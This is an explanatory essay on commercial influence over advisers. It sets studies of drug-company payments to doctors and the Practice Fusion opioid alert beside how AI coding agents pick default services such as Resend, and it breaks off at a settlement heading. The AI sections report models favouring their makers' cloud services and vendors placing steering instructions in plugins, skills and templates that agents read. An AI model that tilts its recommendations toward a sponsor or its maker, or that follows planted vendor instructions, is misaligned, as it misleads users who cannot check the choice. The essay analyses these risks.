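# Commercial Influence on Expert Advisers: From Payments to Doctors to Defaults in Coding Assistants

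## Paid influence on advisers, and why coding assistants raise the same question

Companies that sell through advisers have a reason to give those advisers something. An adviser is a person or program, such as a doctor, that chooses or recommends on behalf of someone who knows less. For example, a sales representative might bring lunch to a clinic and talk about rosuvastatin, a brand-name drug that lowers cholesterol. Some weeks later, a doctor who ate the lunch might prescribe rosuvastatin to a patient when several other drugs would also be suitable. Such lunches are common in the United States. In *Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for medicare beneficiaries* (2016), DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues counted 63,524 industry payments tied to four promoted drugs in the last five months of 2013. Nearly all were meals, worth less than $20 on average. Physicians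 who had accepted even one meal prescribed the promoted drug at a higher rate than other physicians, though the comparison doesn't establish that the meal was the cause.

A software developer whose half-built web application has to send invitations and password resets might open Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and type "add email functionality to this app". Like any coding assistant, Claude Code writes and changes code on request, but it also installs software and runs commands. *Resend*, by Amplifying, a firm that benchmarks coding agents, records a run in which Claude Code installed the software for Resend, a commercial email service, and wrote the code to send the application's mail through it. The request had not named a service. Claude Code chose Resend in 64 of the 102 email runs with an identifiable choice. Amplifying reports no payment behind these choices. Even so, Claude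 Code's choice brought Resend a likely customer, and the company would have had good reason to pay for that.

### The structure of a delegated choice

The patient and the developer both let an adviser make a choice that they cannot easily judge. The patient takes the drug and pays for it, directly or through an insurer. The developer pays for the service and does the work of replacing it if it turns out badly. The company that sells the drug or service gains a sale, though it took no part in the conversation.

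The patient and the developer are both buying what economists call a credence good. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, define this as a good where an expert knows more about the quality a consumer needs than the consumer does. After a repair, a car owner can tell that the car runs again, but not whether a small adjustment would have worked as well as the new engine. If the owner can't check the work, the garage can make a minor repair and bill for a major one. Checking the work prevents that fraud, but the garage can still sell a repair that the car didn't need.

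A developer can read every line a coding agent wrote, confirm that it installed the email service Resend, and watch the test email arrive, and still not know whether another service would have been cheaper or suited the application better. Some developers do know because they have used the alternatives, and for them the problem mostly goes away. A similar pattern appears in medicine. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family.

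Inderst and Ottaviani (2011), in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, modelled what sellers do with such an opening. Two firms sell products A and B through a single adviser. One product suits the customer better, and the adviser privately holds a probability q that it is A. The firms pay the adviser commissions on sales; call them a and b. The adviser also gains an amount w if the customer ends up with the suitable product, out of conscience, fear of liability or care for a reputation. An adviser who adds up these gains recommends A whenever

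a + qw ≥ b + (1 − q)w, which is the same as q ≥ 1/2 − (a − b)/(2w).

With equal commissions the threshold is one half, and the adviser recommends the product more likely to suit the customer. Suppose instead that A's maker pays 20 more than B's and that w is 100. The threshold drops to 0.4. The adviser now recommends A to customers for whom it has between a 40 and a 50 percent chance of being right, even though B is more likely to suit them. Everyone else gets the same advice as before. So a modest difference in commission changes the advice only in close cases, where each customer loses least and where an outsider would have most trouble proving that the advice was wrong.

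In this model, commissions don't always make advice worse. When the two firms are equally efficient, their payments balance, and the advice stays accurate however little the adviser cares about suitability. Inderst and Ottaviani even find that moderate commissions can help by steering customers towards the firm with lower costs. But customers in the model know that the adviser earns commissions and interpret the advice accordingly, which a developer would not do if they had never thought about whether a coding agent might have sponsors.

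With an AI assistant, the adviser's role is also divided between a program that makes the recommendation and a company that decides how the program behaves. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, bases an argument on this arrangement of user, program and company. The company keeps discretion over the system, while users come to rely on it without access to its training data or evaluation procedures, so they cannot verify that it is working in their interests. Lange concludes that the company owes its users duties like those of a trustee, including loyalty, and can breach them without harming anyone. How far this applies to coding is debatable, because Lange's duties become more demanding as users rely more on the system, and are stricter for a companion app than for a productivity tool. But Lange's account of what the company can see and users cannot fits coding agents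 well enough. In terms of the commission model, the company would receive the payment, and w would have to come from its concern for its users and its reputation.

### From a request to a shipped product

Developers rarely write a whole application themselves. They also use libraries, which are ready-made code that a program can call, for instance to format dates or connect to an email service. Libraries are usually distributed as packages. npm's *About packages and modules* defines a package on the npm registry, a public collection of JavaScript code, as a file or folder described by a package.json file. A developer can add one to a project with a one-line command. Often a package only connects a program to a vendor's service. The Resend package, for example, passes messages to Resend's computers, which run the service that Resend sells.

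Much the same is true of a cloud provider, a company such as Amazon or Google that rents out computing over the internet. In *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing*, Mell and Grance describe a shared pool of servers, storage and other resources that customers can use at short notice. An application that stores its files with one provider contains code written for that provider, so moving to another means changing the code.

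A coding agent makes these choices as it works. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the work into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. For the email request, the agent reads the project's files to learn which framework the application uses. It then chooses a service, runs the install command, and writes one file that connects to the service with the developer's secret key and another that sends the invitations. It may also run tests to check its work. Once the changes are committed to the project's history, users get them in the next release. As Ong and Vikati (2026) write in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, "The tool it picks is the tool that ships." With an ordinary chatbot, the developer would have to copy the suggestion into the project by hand, and might reconsider while doing so.

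People can still step in. Anthropic notes that a user can interrupt Claude Code at any point. When Ong and Vikati sent it 2,430 open-ended requests, they could not identify a main choice in 357 cases, and in more than half of those the agent had stopped to ask a question or request permission. Most commercial services also need an account, which a human has to open, and this can change the outcome. In one run with a newer model, reported in *What Fable Actually Chooses* (Ong and Vikati, 2026), the model wrote its own login code because the hosted service Supabase required an account and keys that only the developer could create.

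A choice that gets past these points tends to spread through the project. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) had agents build ten-file projects and found that a provider chosen in the first file often reappeared in later files whose tasks did not call for it.

The model receives other text besides the developer's request. A system prompt contains instructions that set the assistant's role and limits, and Real Python's *system prompt* says these take priority over what the user types. The company behind a product normally writes the system prompt and can include routine commercial information. For example, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the prompt in the Claude web and mobile apps includes information about Anthropic's current models and products. Text can also come from an MCP server, a program that gives an agent tools and data through the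 Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic created. A database company's MCP server might let the agent look up the structure of a customer's tables and then change it. Users decide which servers to connect, but the vendor usually writes what the server offers.

### Four sources of a tilted choice

When the user names no product, the one the assistant picks becomes the default, the option that takes effect because nobody chose otherwise. Something has to be the default, so a lopsided record of choices is not a sign of wrongdoing. A model shows provider bias if it systematically prefers one company's services when the user has named none, whatever the cause. Four causes matter here.

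The most mundane explanation is popularity in the training data. A language model learns from large amounts of code, tutorials and forum answers, and tends to reproduce what appeared most often. Ong, in *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack*, considers this the biggest driver, partly because the published instructions of Claude Code and its rival Codex name no preferred frameworks. But total popularity can't explain every choice. Redux, a long-established library for managing an application's state, won none of the 88 choices in its category, although it plainly appeared in the model's training data. Ong suggests that recent writing has more influence. That may be right, but nobody in this work retrained a model to check, and Ong and Vikati concede that they cannot separate the effect of a tool's quality from that of its frequency in the data. Amplifying, which published both studies,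 also sells benchmarks of this kind to software vendors, so it has a commercial interest in the idea that agents' choices move markets.

Self-preference means favouring the products of the company that made or owns the assistant. Catal and colleagues give an example from a messaging task, in which Nova Pro, an Amazon model, wrote code for Amazon's queue service, while the other models they show used Google's equivalent. One such case is weak evidence, since Amazon's service is popular in its own right. They therefore compared models from companies that sell cloud services with models from companies that have no known tie to the services in the test, and counted only how much more often the first group chose their own company's services. Many of the models did so more often. This may not be deliberate, since a company might get the same result by training its model on plenty of its own documentation,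 and Catal and colleagues warn against reading their figures as evidence of intent.

Payment by a third party is the closest match to buying a doctor lunch. A vendor could pay the assistant's maker for a line in the system prompt, for favourable examples in training, or for a place among the suggestions users see. In practice, paid and unpaid influence can be hard to tell apart. Ong lists evaluation partnerships, joint marketing and a mention in the maker's official prompting guide as ways for a vendor to get into a model's defaults, but does not report whether any of them involve payment.

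A vendor can also bypass the assistant's maker by putting promotion into material that the agent reads while it works. Resend's *Send emails* presents the company's Claude Code plugin as a one-click install. The plugin bundles an MCP server with "skills", files of instructions that the agent consults when a task seems to call for them. Vercel, a hosting company, publishes a set of more than 40 rules for building web pages. Much of this is good documentation, and a developer who installs Resend's plugin has presumably already chosen Resend. Starter templates are a harder case because many developers copy them without reading every file, and a single line in an instruction file will steer the agent in every project built from the copy. The vendor spends money on writing this material but need not pay the assistant's maker anything.

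Popularity requires no payment to anybody, and self-preference brings the maker sales without one. Only third-party payment gives the maker a sponsor's money. Yet all four can produce the same line in the finished project, one that imports the Resend package. The assistant's explanation doesn't help much to tell them apart. In the email run, Claude Code recommended Resend for its clean interface and reliable delivery, and it could have given the same reasons with or without a sponsor. The sponsor effect is the change in a model's choices that a commercial interest causes. To isolate it, a tester has to run the same model with and without that interest. Popularity then affects both runs equally and doesn't contribute to the difference between them.

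The sources can also become harder to tell apart over time. Ong describes a plausible loop in which agents recommend a tool, developers adopt it and publish code that uses it, and the next model learns from that code. A vendor's paid promotion this year could then look like ordinary popularity in a later model. Ong has not measured the loop from end to end.

### Where the doctor and the assistant differ

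A doctor who accepts lunch from a drug company may feel grateful, or may simply remember the brand. A payment can influence a coding model only through the people who train or configure it. Drug companies also have to win over many separate prescribers (DeJong and colleagues studied 279,669 physicians), whereas a handful of companies make the leading coding models, and one change to a model or its instructions can reach all of its users. Comparing projects of the same kind, Ong and Vikati found that three Claude models agreed on the top tool in 18 of 20 categories. However, a developer can overrule an agent with one line in a project file, such as "Use Zustand for state", whereas a patient cannot write a prescription. The developer still has to think of adding that line, and Catal and colleagues point to survey evidence that developers do not always check AI-written code before they commit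 it.

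## Studies of industry payments and doctors' prescribing

Since August 2013, companies that sell drugs or medical devices in the United States have had to record what they give to doctors. The government publishes these records in Open Payments, a database that lists the doctor, drug, value and kind of benefit. In *Drug Firms' Payments and Physicians' Prescribing Behavior in Medicare Part D*, Carey, Lieber and Miller (2020) counted nearly four million industry payments for 574 drugs through 2015. More than 95 percent were for food, worth $16 on average. Payments for speaking, consulting and travel were rare, but they averaged over $1,200 and made up most of the money.

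Researchers match these entries to prescriptions under Medicare, the federal insurance for people over 65 and people with disabilities, so most of the evidence concerns older patients. Part D of Medicare, which covers drugs that patients take at home, accounts for about 30 percent of US spending on retail prescriptions. Open Payments leaves out free samples and visits in which a sales representative discussed a drug but gave the doctor nothing.

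### Paid doctors against unpaid doctors

The best-known comparison is the study of sponsored meals by DeJong and colleagues. It covered physicians who had written more than 20 Medicare prescriptions in one of four drug classes, according to TCTMD's *When Industry Pays for Meals*. In each class the researchers took the most-prescribed brand-name drug and measured how often doctors chose it over the alternatives. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Doctors who accept industry lunches prescribe more promoted drugs* gives the results for physicians who had accepted a single meal, compared with those who had accepted none:

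| Promoted drug | Alternatives | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Rosuvastatin (Crestor) | Other statins, for cholesterol | 1.18 |
| Olmesartan (Benicar) | Other ACE inhibitors and ARBs, for blood pressure | 1.52 |
| Nebivolol (Bystolic) | Other beta-blockers, for blood pressure | 1.70 |
| Desvenlafaxine (Pristiq) | Other antidepressants of the SSRI and SNRI types | 2.18 |

Odds are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and an odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's. It is easy to misread as a ratio of probabilities. Fortune's *A Cheap Lunch From a Pharma Rep Can Influence Doctors' Prescriptions* (2016) reported the last figure as "118% more likely", which is about right for a drug that doctors seldom choose. If unpaid doctors chose it 1 percent of the time, paid doctors would choose it a little over 2 percent of the time. But if unpaid doctors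 chose a drug 50 percent of the time, the same odds ratio would mean that paid doctors chose it about 69 percent of the time.

Cancer doctors show a similar pattern, with one exception. Mitchell, Winn and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the strength of the association between industry payments and prescribing practices*, compared physicians who had received money or meals from a drug's maker in each of three years with physicians who had received nothing. They measured how much each group used that drug in 2015, relative to its rivals for the same cancer. Physicians with three years of payments used it 1.81 times as much for kidney cancer, 1.69 times for lung cancer and 1.22 times for chronic myeloid leukaemia. There was no detectable difference for prostate cancer, where physicians chose between just two drugs and the ratio was 0.97.

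The largest differences are in opioid prescribing. Hollander, Donohue and colleagues (2019) ranked 236,103 physicians within their specialties by the share of their prescriptions that were for opioids, then compared those ranks with the opioid-related gifts each physician had accepted in the year before. Primary care doctors who had accepted $100 or more had 3.4 times the odds of being in the top quarter. (If about 25 percent of doctors without such gifts were in the top quarter, about 53 percent of those with them would be.) Those who had accepted less than $20 had 1.6 times the odds. For gifts of $100 or more, the ratio was above 12 among psychiatrists and neurologists and about 1.5 among oncologists. Pain specialists who had accepted less than $20 had no higher odds than those without gifts, perhaps because opioids already made up nearly half of pain specialists' prescriptions, which may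 have left sales representatives little room to increase that share.

The main systematic review, *Are financial payments from the pharmaceutical industry associated with physician prescribing?* (Mitchell, Trivedi and colleagues, 2021), covered 36 studies containing 101 separate analyses. Payments were associated with more prescribing in 89 of the analyses, and no study found only null results. But the reviewers judged 21 of the studies to be at serious risk of bias, and agreement among the studies provides little reassurance if they share the same flaw.

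### Whom the companies choose to pay

Drug companies monitor what doctors prescribe, and their sales representatives court heavy prescribers, for example by buying them lunch. In the data of Carey, Lieber and Miller, doctors who would later receive a payment for a drug were already prescribing 9 percent more of it by value than doctors who never would. Simply comparing the two groups therefore overstates the effect of payments, because some of the difference existed beforehand.

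*Association between industry payments and prescriptions of long-acting insulin* gives an idea of how large the distortion can be. It covers 102,590 physicians, with paid and unpaid ones matched on their measured characteristics. Those who received payments in 2016 had 57.8 more insulin claims in 2017 than those who did not. But from 2016 to 2017 their claims grew by only 2.4 more than the unpaid physicians' claims, so about 55 of the 58 extra claims were already there in 2016. Taking 57.8 as the effect of a year's payments would therefore probably be wrong by a wide margin, but 2.4 is not the true effect either, because payments in 2016 or earlier may already have raised the 2016 total.

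Mitchell, Trivedi and colleagues argue that payments seem to influence prescribing, because prescribing rises with the amount paid and the payments come first. But both patterns can also arise if companies target doctors who already prescribe heavily. If a company spends the most on the doctors who prescribe the most, payments and prescriptions will rise together even if the payments have no effect. And because doctors' habits persist, this year's heavy prescribers will usually be next year's too, so payments in one year will be associated with prescriptions in the next. A 2026 review of opioid research, *Associations between pharmaceutical industry interactions with physicians and chronic nonmalignant pain management*, also gives targeting as a possible reason why eight of its studies found more prescribing at higher levels of payment.

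### The same doctor before and after a payment

One way to avoid comparing different doctors is to compare each doctor's prescriptions just before a payment with those just after it, which economists call an event study. Researchers can't observe the same decision by a doctor both with and without a sponsor, as a tester can with a model.

Carey, Lieber and Miller did this month by month. In simplified form, their model of how much doctor p prescribes of drug d in month t is

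y(p,d,t) = δ(p,d) + δ(d,t) + β(r) + error,

where r is the number of months since the doctor's first payment for the drug, and β(r) applies only to doctors who received one. The term δ(p,d) is a doctor-drug fixed effect, a separate constant for each pairing of a doctor with a drug. It absorbs every lasting reason why this doctor uses this drug, such as a specialty, a stable mix of patients or an old preference. A company can therefore court its keenest prescribers without biasing the result. The term δ(d,t) absorbs whatever happens to the drug everywhere that month, for instance a television campaign.

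The remaining comparison is a difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change among unpaid doctors from the change among paid doctors over the same months. Suppose a paid doctor has 10 patients a month on a drug before the first lunch and 11 afterwards, while the average unpaid doctor goes from 4 to 4.5. The estimated effect is 1 minus 0.5, or half a patient a month, and the gap between their starting levels doesn't affect it.

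The method assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the payments. That can't be observed, but Carey, Lieber and Miller checked the months before the payment and found no difference in trend. Paid doctors began to prescribe more of the promoted drug from the month of the payment. Over the following year, the number of patients on the drug was 1.8 percent higher and spending on it was 7.6 percent higher. Spending rose more because the effect came mainly from expensive drugs. After about nine months, the number of patients drifted back towards its old level.

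These effects are far smaller than the odds ratios from the lunch study might suggest, though the two measure different things. The payments are still worth the money to a company. Carey, Lieber and Miller estimate that a first payment and its follow-ups bring in $3,051 of extra sales within a year and cost $596 in lunches and representatives' time. They call this calculation speculative because it takes the cost of a visit from another study and assumes that doctors treat their other patients the same way as those on Medicare.

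Fixed effects remove lasting differences between doctors, but not other influences on prescribing that arise in the same month as the lunch. For example, a doctor who has just decided to try a new drug might agree to see the representative for that reason. The flat trend before the lunch makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The estimate also includes the effects of everything that came with the first payment, including the sales talk and any later lunches.

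An earlier draft, which Carey, Lieber and Miller (2017) circulated under the same title, also included a test based on patients who changed doctors. It used payments that fourteen companies had disclosed under legal settlements. Of the 1.8 million patients, about 160,000 moved home, and some of them needed a new doctor to prescribe a drug they already took. For example, a patient on a statin might move from a doctor who had received nothing from statin makers to one who had received lunches from one of them. The patient's cholesterol is much the same after the move, so a switch to that company's statin probably comes from the doctor. Spending on the paying company's drugs rose after such changes.

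The test with movers addresses the concern that paid doctors merely have patients who need the drug more, but it does not show whether the new doctor already liked the drug before any representative called. The event study addresses that possibility by comparing doctors only with their own past, so the two designs are more convincing together than alone.

### A predicted counterfactual for each doctor

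In *The Cost of Influence*, Newham and Valente tried to estimate the effect of payments on individual doctors, because an average can hide a good deal of variation. They predicted the number of brand-name diabetes drugs that each of 1,720 physicians in Maine, New Hampshire and Vermont would have prescribed in a given year between 2014 and 2017 without payments.

Newham and Valente first estimated how likely each doctor was to receive a payment, given traits such as specialty, the age and health of the patients, and local rates of diabetes. They compared paid and unpaid doctors with similar traits, and dropped any doctor who had no match. They then used a causal forest, a machine-learning method that builds many decision trees to sort doctors into small groups of similar doctors. Within each group, they took each doctor's actual payments and prescriptions and subtracted the amounts that the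 doctor's traits would predict. If doctors who received more money than predicted also wrote more brand-name prescriptions than predicted, Newham and Valente attributed the extra prescriptions to the payments.

On this estimate, every $10 in payments led to 0.8 more claims for brand-name drugs, and the average payment raised these claims 4.8 percent above what they would have been without it. The effect ranged from 2 to 11 percent across doctors, and about 80 percent of the individual estimates were positive and statistically significant. The median paid doctor received three payments a year, worth only $30 in total.

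Newham and Valente's average is close to those from event studies, which is reassuring because the two methods have different weaknesses. Newham and Valente rely on predictions from doctors' measured traits, which will be wrong if companies know something about a doctor that the data don't contain. They checked how strong such a hidden factor would have to be to overturn their result, and concluded that this was unlikely. Their use of annual totals is a bigger limitation. The totals match a lunch in December with prescriptions from the whole year, so they don't show which came first. Carey, Lieber and Miller could follow the order of events by month.

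### Colleagues who received nothing

Some doctors are valuable to a drug company for their influence on other doctors as well as for the prescriptions they write. Agha and Zeltzer (2019), in *Drug Diffusion Through Peer Networks*, studied three new blood thinners, Eliquis, Pradaxa and Xarelto, whose makers spent $103 million on doctors from 2014 to 2016. Roughly a third of primary care doctors and cardiologists accepted food for any one of the drugs. Only 0.3 percent received speaking or consulting fees, which Agha and Zeltzer call compensation, and these doctors averaged $38,261 each over the three years. Most were cardiologists, and they shared patients with unusually many other doctors.

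Agha and Zeltzer counted two doctors as peers if they had treated at least 11 of the same Medicare patients in 2013, and measured how a doctor's prescriptions changed after a peer received a fee. In their sample, which covers only part of each doctor's practice, doctors prescribed the drug to 0.37 more patients in a quarter when they received a fee, a rise of 6 percent. Food added 0.06 patients, a rise of 5 percent from a much lower base. Each peer of a doctor who received a fee added 0.02 patients, or just under 2 percent. Recipients had more than 60 peers on average, so together the peers added about 1.2 patients, three times as many as the doctor who took the fee.

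Agha and Zeltzer estimate that payments of all kinds raised prescriptions of the three drugs across the whole market by 23 percent over three years, and that a quarter of the increase came from these peers. A register of payments would list no payments to most of them.

Studying peers also helps with the targeting problem, because the company did not select them. But they may resemble the colleague it did select, and doctors who favor new drugs may work together. Agha and Zeltzer still found the effect after accounting for regional changes in the use of each drug. It was stronger between doctors who shared more patients, and it persisted between doctors in different practices.

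The weak point is that use of the drugs was already rising faster among doctors who would later receive money or food, and among their peers, than among other doctors. Agha and Zeltzer subtracted a straight-line trend and found that growth accelerated after the first payment. That is reasonable, but the adoption of a new drug seldom follows a straight line, so some of the acceleration might have happened anyway. The estimates of the direct effects also fell between versions of the paper. Carey, Lieber and Miller cite an earlier version for effects of 10 percent from small payments and 65 percent from large ones, compared with 5 and 6 percent in the revision. The existence of a spillover to colleagues seems better established than its size.

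### Whether payments inform doctors

None of this proves that anybody is worse off. A sales representative may be the quickest way for a busy doctor to hear about a new drug, and if the drug is good, patients should want doctors to prescribe it more. Fortune reports that PhRMA, the industry's trade group, made a related objection to the lunch study, disputing the suggestion of manipulation. This defence can be tested. If doctors learn something useful from sales visits, they should choose better drugs or pick the right patients more often, and in a disease like cancer more of their patients should survive.

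Patent expiry offers a test of whether paid doctors are simply loyal to the company. When a patent runs out, other firms can sell cheaper generic versions, and patients whose doctors keep them on the brand pay more for the same drug. Carey, Lieber and Miller studied five drugs that lost patent protection, including the antipsychotic Abilify and the painkiller Celebrex. Paid doctors moved their patients to the generic at least as fast as unpaid ones. The 2017 draft reported the same result for four other drugs, including the statin Lipitor.

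These results are evidence against crude loyalty, but weaker evidence than they might seem. Companies cut their payments sharply as the generic arrived, so this was a test of whether earlier lunches still influenced prescribing after the visits had stopped. State laws also let pharmacists switch patients to the generic unless the doctor or patient objects. Carey, Lieber and Miller also cite a study by Engelberg, Parsons and Tefft that found the opposite, using a doctor's distance from a company's headquarters to predict who would be paid.

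Carey, Lieber and Miller also tested whether payments affected the quality of the drugs doctors prescribed. They collected clinical trial results for statins, one type of blood-pressure drug and antipsychotics, and scored each drug on a single measure, such as the percentage by which a statin lowers LDL cholesterol. They then computed the average score of the drugs each doctor prescribed. Payments did not change this average, and the data rule out a fall of more than 0.007 standard deviations. The 2017 draft had reported a modest improvement, but the later version, which covers nearly all companies instead of fourteen, did not find one.

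This tight bound applies to the average across all of a doctor's patients in the class, and a payment changes the treatment of very few of them. If the promoted drug has a quarter of the class, a 2 percent rise in its patients moves about one patient in 200. Even if every one of those patients went to a drug a full standard deviation weaker, the doctor's average would fall by only 0.005 standard deviations. The test can show that payments don't worsen a doctor's prescribing in general, but it provides little evidence about the patients whose prescriptions changed.

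Studies of which patients received the drug are more informative. Agha and Zeltzer examined patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, for whom guidelines set out when a blood thinner is advisable. Payments led to more prescriptions both for patients whom the guidelines recommend treating and for patients with a reason not to take the drug. Neither the paid doctors nor their peers followed the guidelines more closely afterwards. This counts against the argument that payments inform doctors, since good evidence from a representative should have helped them choose the right patients to treat.

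Research on cancer treatment has found a similar link, though with weaker study designs. *Pharmaceutical industry payments and delivery of non-recommended and low value cancer drugs* (Mitchell, Dusetzina and colleagues, 2023; summarised in Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *New study finds oncologists more likely to provide low-value care*) examined four treatments that guidelines advise against or that offer poor value for the patients concerned. After adjustment for the doctors' characteristics, payments were associated with a 7 percent increase in the use of denosumab for prostate cancer patients who should not have had it, and a 2 percent increase in the use of Abraxane, a costly brand of an older drug. There was no significant difference for the other two treatments. *Association between industry payments and prescribing costly medications*, which covered 667,278 physicians, also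 links payments to the prescribing of expensive drugs of doubtful added benefit, such as pills that combine two existing medicines. Both studies compare paid with unpaid doctors, so the targeting problem applies to them too.

*Nothing for Something* (Carey, Daly and Li, 2024) went further than the other studies because it could track patients' deaths. It used the event-study design for cancer drugs that doctors give by injection or infusion. Nearly all of the payments were meals, and 90 percent were worth less than $35. Spending on the promoted drug jumped in the month of the payment and stayed about 4 percent higher over the year. Spending on all cancer drugs rose by 8.9 percent, and the number of patients receiving them rose by 6.3 percent. The additional patients were healthier, so by the third quarter the predicted death rate among the doctor's patients had fallen by about 5 percent.

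Carey, Daly and Li found no change in deaths within twelve months, although patients were healthier and took more expensive drugs, which should have reduced deaths. Their data rule out a fall of more than 0.74 percentage points, or about 0.2 points after adjusting for the healthier mix of patients. For comparison, they calculate from the medical literature that recent immunotherapies should have lowered the death rate by about 2 points. They conclude that the extra spending did not improve survival.

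That conclusion is stronger than the comparison allows. The 2-point figure assumes that all of a paid doctor's patients got the benefit of newer drugs, but most patients' treatment did not change. If a payment altered treatment for 9 percent of patients and each got the full benefit, the average death rate would fall by about 0.18 points, which is just within the tighter limit. Carey, Daly and Li also note that benefits might appear only after the two years they could observe. The study does show that the extra spending had no visible benefit and that some of it went to patients who were less ill. The cost is easier to estimate, at about $11,000 in drugs in the year after a doctor's first payment, counting only a one-in-five sample of Medicare patients.

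Researchers have found little support for the information defence where they could test it. They have also found little support for the strongest accusation, that paid doctors generally prescribe worse drugs. The firm finding is that paid doctors' prescribing costs more.

### Reciprocity, information and salience

Three things might explain how a $16 lunch could influence the prescribing of a doctor who earns a hundred thousand times as much over a few years. The first is reciprocity, the urge to return a favour. The second is information, since the lunch comes with a talk about the drug. The third is salience, because a doctor who heard a brand name last week may think of it first when seeing the next patient. Asking doctors doesn't help much. *Interactions between physicians and the pharmaceutical industry generally and sales representatives specifically*, a review of older research, describes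 doctors whose use of two drugs tripled after an all-expenses-paid symposium at a tourist resort, and who insisted that the trip had made no difference.

If doctors returned favours in proportion to their value, larger payments would lead to more prescribing. Comparisons of paid and unpaid doctors seem to show this. Hollander and colleagues found much higher odds of prescribing when payments exceeded $100, and Mitchell, Winn and colleagues also found more prescribing among doctors who received over $100 a year. Much of this pattern disappears in studies that account for targeting. When Carey, Lieber and Miller restricted their event study to payments of $20 or less, spending rose by $11 a month over the first half-year, compared with $12 for payments of all sizes. Newham and Valente found no relation between the strength of a doctor's response and the total value received. These findings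 make it unlikely that companies are simply buying prescriptions, but they don't rule out reciprocity, because people may feel obliged by a gift regardless of its value.

The few doctors with large fees probably respond for different reasons than those who received only meals. In the blood-thinner data, the doctors with large fees cut back on rival drugs, as one might expect when their income and public reputation depend on one product, while the others did not cut back significantly. Many of the paid doctors' peers had received nothing, so they can't have been returning a favour. They may have learned about the drug from a colleague's talk or noticed it in a shared patient's records. Agha and Zeltzer's finding that the effect on peers grows with the number of shared patients is consistent with both explanations.

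Information must play some part, since a doctor can't prescribe a drug without having heard of it. Carey, Lieber and Miller cite work by Narayanan and colleagues which found that marketing mainly informs during a drug's first 6 to 14 months on the market and mainly persuades after that. But knowledge that a drug works well should last, while the effect of a payment mostly fades within a year. Salience fits this timing better. It would explain why prescribing rises immediately, why doctors gradually return to old habits, and why the size of the gift doesn't matter. However, none of these studies measured salience directly, and the payment records don't separate the food from the talk, so the only evidence for salience is that it fits the pattern. A conclusive test would have to send representatives to some doctors with lunch and to others without it.

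Newham and Valente's most suggestive result is that the doctors who responded most to payments had many patients whose low-income subsidy left them paying little or nothing for brand-name drugs. In terms of Inderst and Ottaviani's commission model, the doctors behaved as if their concern for the customer included the patient's pharmacy bill, holding back more when the patient would have to pay than when the insurer would. Newham and Valente estimate that drug costs rose by an average of $30 for every dollar a doctor received.

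## A drug company pays for an alert in doctors' software

In 2016 Purdue Pharma, which makes the opioid painkiller OxyContin, agreed to pay nearly $1 million to Practice Fusion, which then added an alert about pain to its medical-records software. This single deal reached about 97,000 health care providers who used the software, whereas a company that buys lunches has to win over doctors one at a time. Practice Fusion later admitted the facts to prosecutors, and two business-school researchers measured what happened to prescribing.

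### How Practice Fusion sold the alert

Practice Fusion generally gave its software to doctors for free. It earned some of its income from drug companies, which paid it to create clinical decision support, the alerts and suggestions that records software shows a doctor during a visit. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion accepted as true, the two companies began talking in autumn 2013. They first discussed a tool to check whether a patient was suitable for long-term opioids, including any history of substance abuse. They dropped that idea and designed an alert to sell more opioids.

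Purdue was worried because doctors had become cautious and the average dose of its leading product, an extended-release opioid (one that releases the drug slowly), was falling. In March 2015 Practice Fusion pitched an alert built around the sales goals of Purdue's three extended-release brands. The alert targeted patients who had never taken opioids and patients on immediate-release opioids, which were less dangerous but less profitable for Purdue. Practice Fusion's staff predicted 2,777 extra patients, $8.5 million to $11.3 million in extra revenue, and a return of about six to eight times the cost. One employee told colleagues to leave the expected return out of the written proposal and explain it in person. A year earlier, someone had warned in an internal email that letting a sponsor influence clinical decisions raised legal problems that a banner advertisement did not.

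The contract, which took effect in March 2016, provided $815,100 for work on the alert and $144,600 for an analysis of past records. Under its terms, the project would follow national guidelines and would not promote any Purdue product. Purdue's marketers were already editing the design, and its director of electronic marketing asked for a box that doctors could tick when they started a patient on an extended-release opioid. Days later, Practice Fusion's account manager sent back a draft that listed these opioids as a treatment. The company's chief medical officer, who lacked experience in treating pain, approved the change.

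### What the doctor saw

The alert went live in July 2016. During a visit, the software prompted the doctor to record the patient's pain on a scale from zero to ten. If the patient had scored four or more at least twice in three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain, another prompt suggested a questionnaire about the pain and its effects on daily life. The last prompt was an instruction to make a follow-up plan, with a drop-down menu of nine options. These included physical therapy, biofeedback, non-opioid painkillers, surgery and referral to a specialist. "Opioid Therapy (short-acting, long-acting/extended release)" was also on the menu, which was in alphabetical order.

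The alert appeared to offer independent medical advice, according to *Health Care Software Firm Fined $145M In Opioid Scheme With Drug Companies* (Mann, 2020). The same software warned doctors about allergies and drug interactions, so they were used to seeing medical prompts in it. Recording a pain score matched a real federal quality measure, and the other treatments in the menu came from an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The menu named no brand, but Purdue didn't need it to because, by its own account, it held 83 percent of the market for branded extended-release opioids and would get most of any growth.

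The menu did leave out the information doctors most needed. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had published guidelines in March 2016, and staff at both companies had read them. The guidelines recommended other treatments over opioids for chronic pain, and immediate-release opioids for patients starting on one. The official label for Purdue's leading product limited it to severe pain that needed round-the-clock treatment and that other drugs could not control. Yet the menu presented extended-release opioids as equal to the other options, even for moderate pain and for patients who had never taken an opioid.

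In December 2016 Practice Fusion presented its results at Purdue's headquarters. The alert had appeared during 21 million visits, and prescriptions were shifting from immediate-release to extended-release opioids. Practice Fusion also reported that only 39 percent of patients on extended-release opioids had less pain afterwards, the lowest figure for any treatment it analysed. The figure is weak evidence about the drugs themselves, since patients with the worst pain may get the strongest ones. A Purdue lawyer at the meeting considered pausing the program because it had not gone through proper legal review. The program continued, and the papers Practice Fusion then supplied for the review did not explain the commercial purpose. By spring 2019, when the alert stopped, it had appeared about 230 million times.

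### The settlement of 2020

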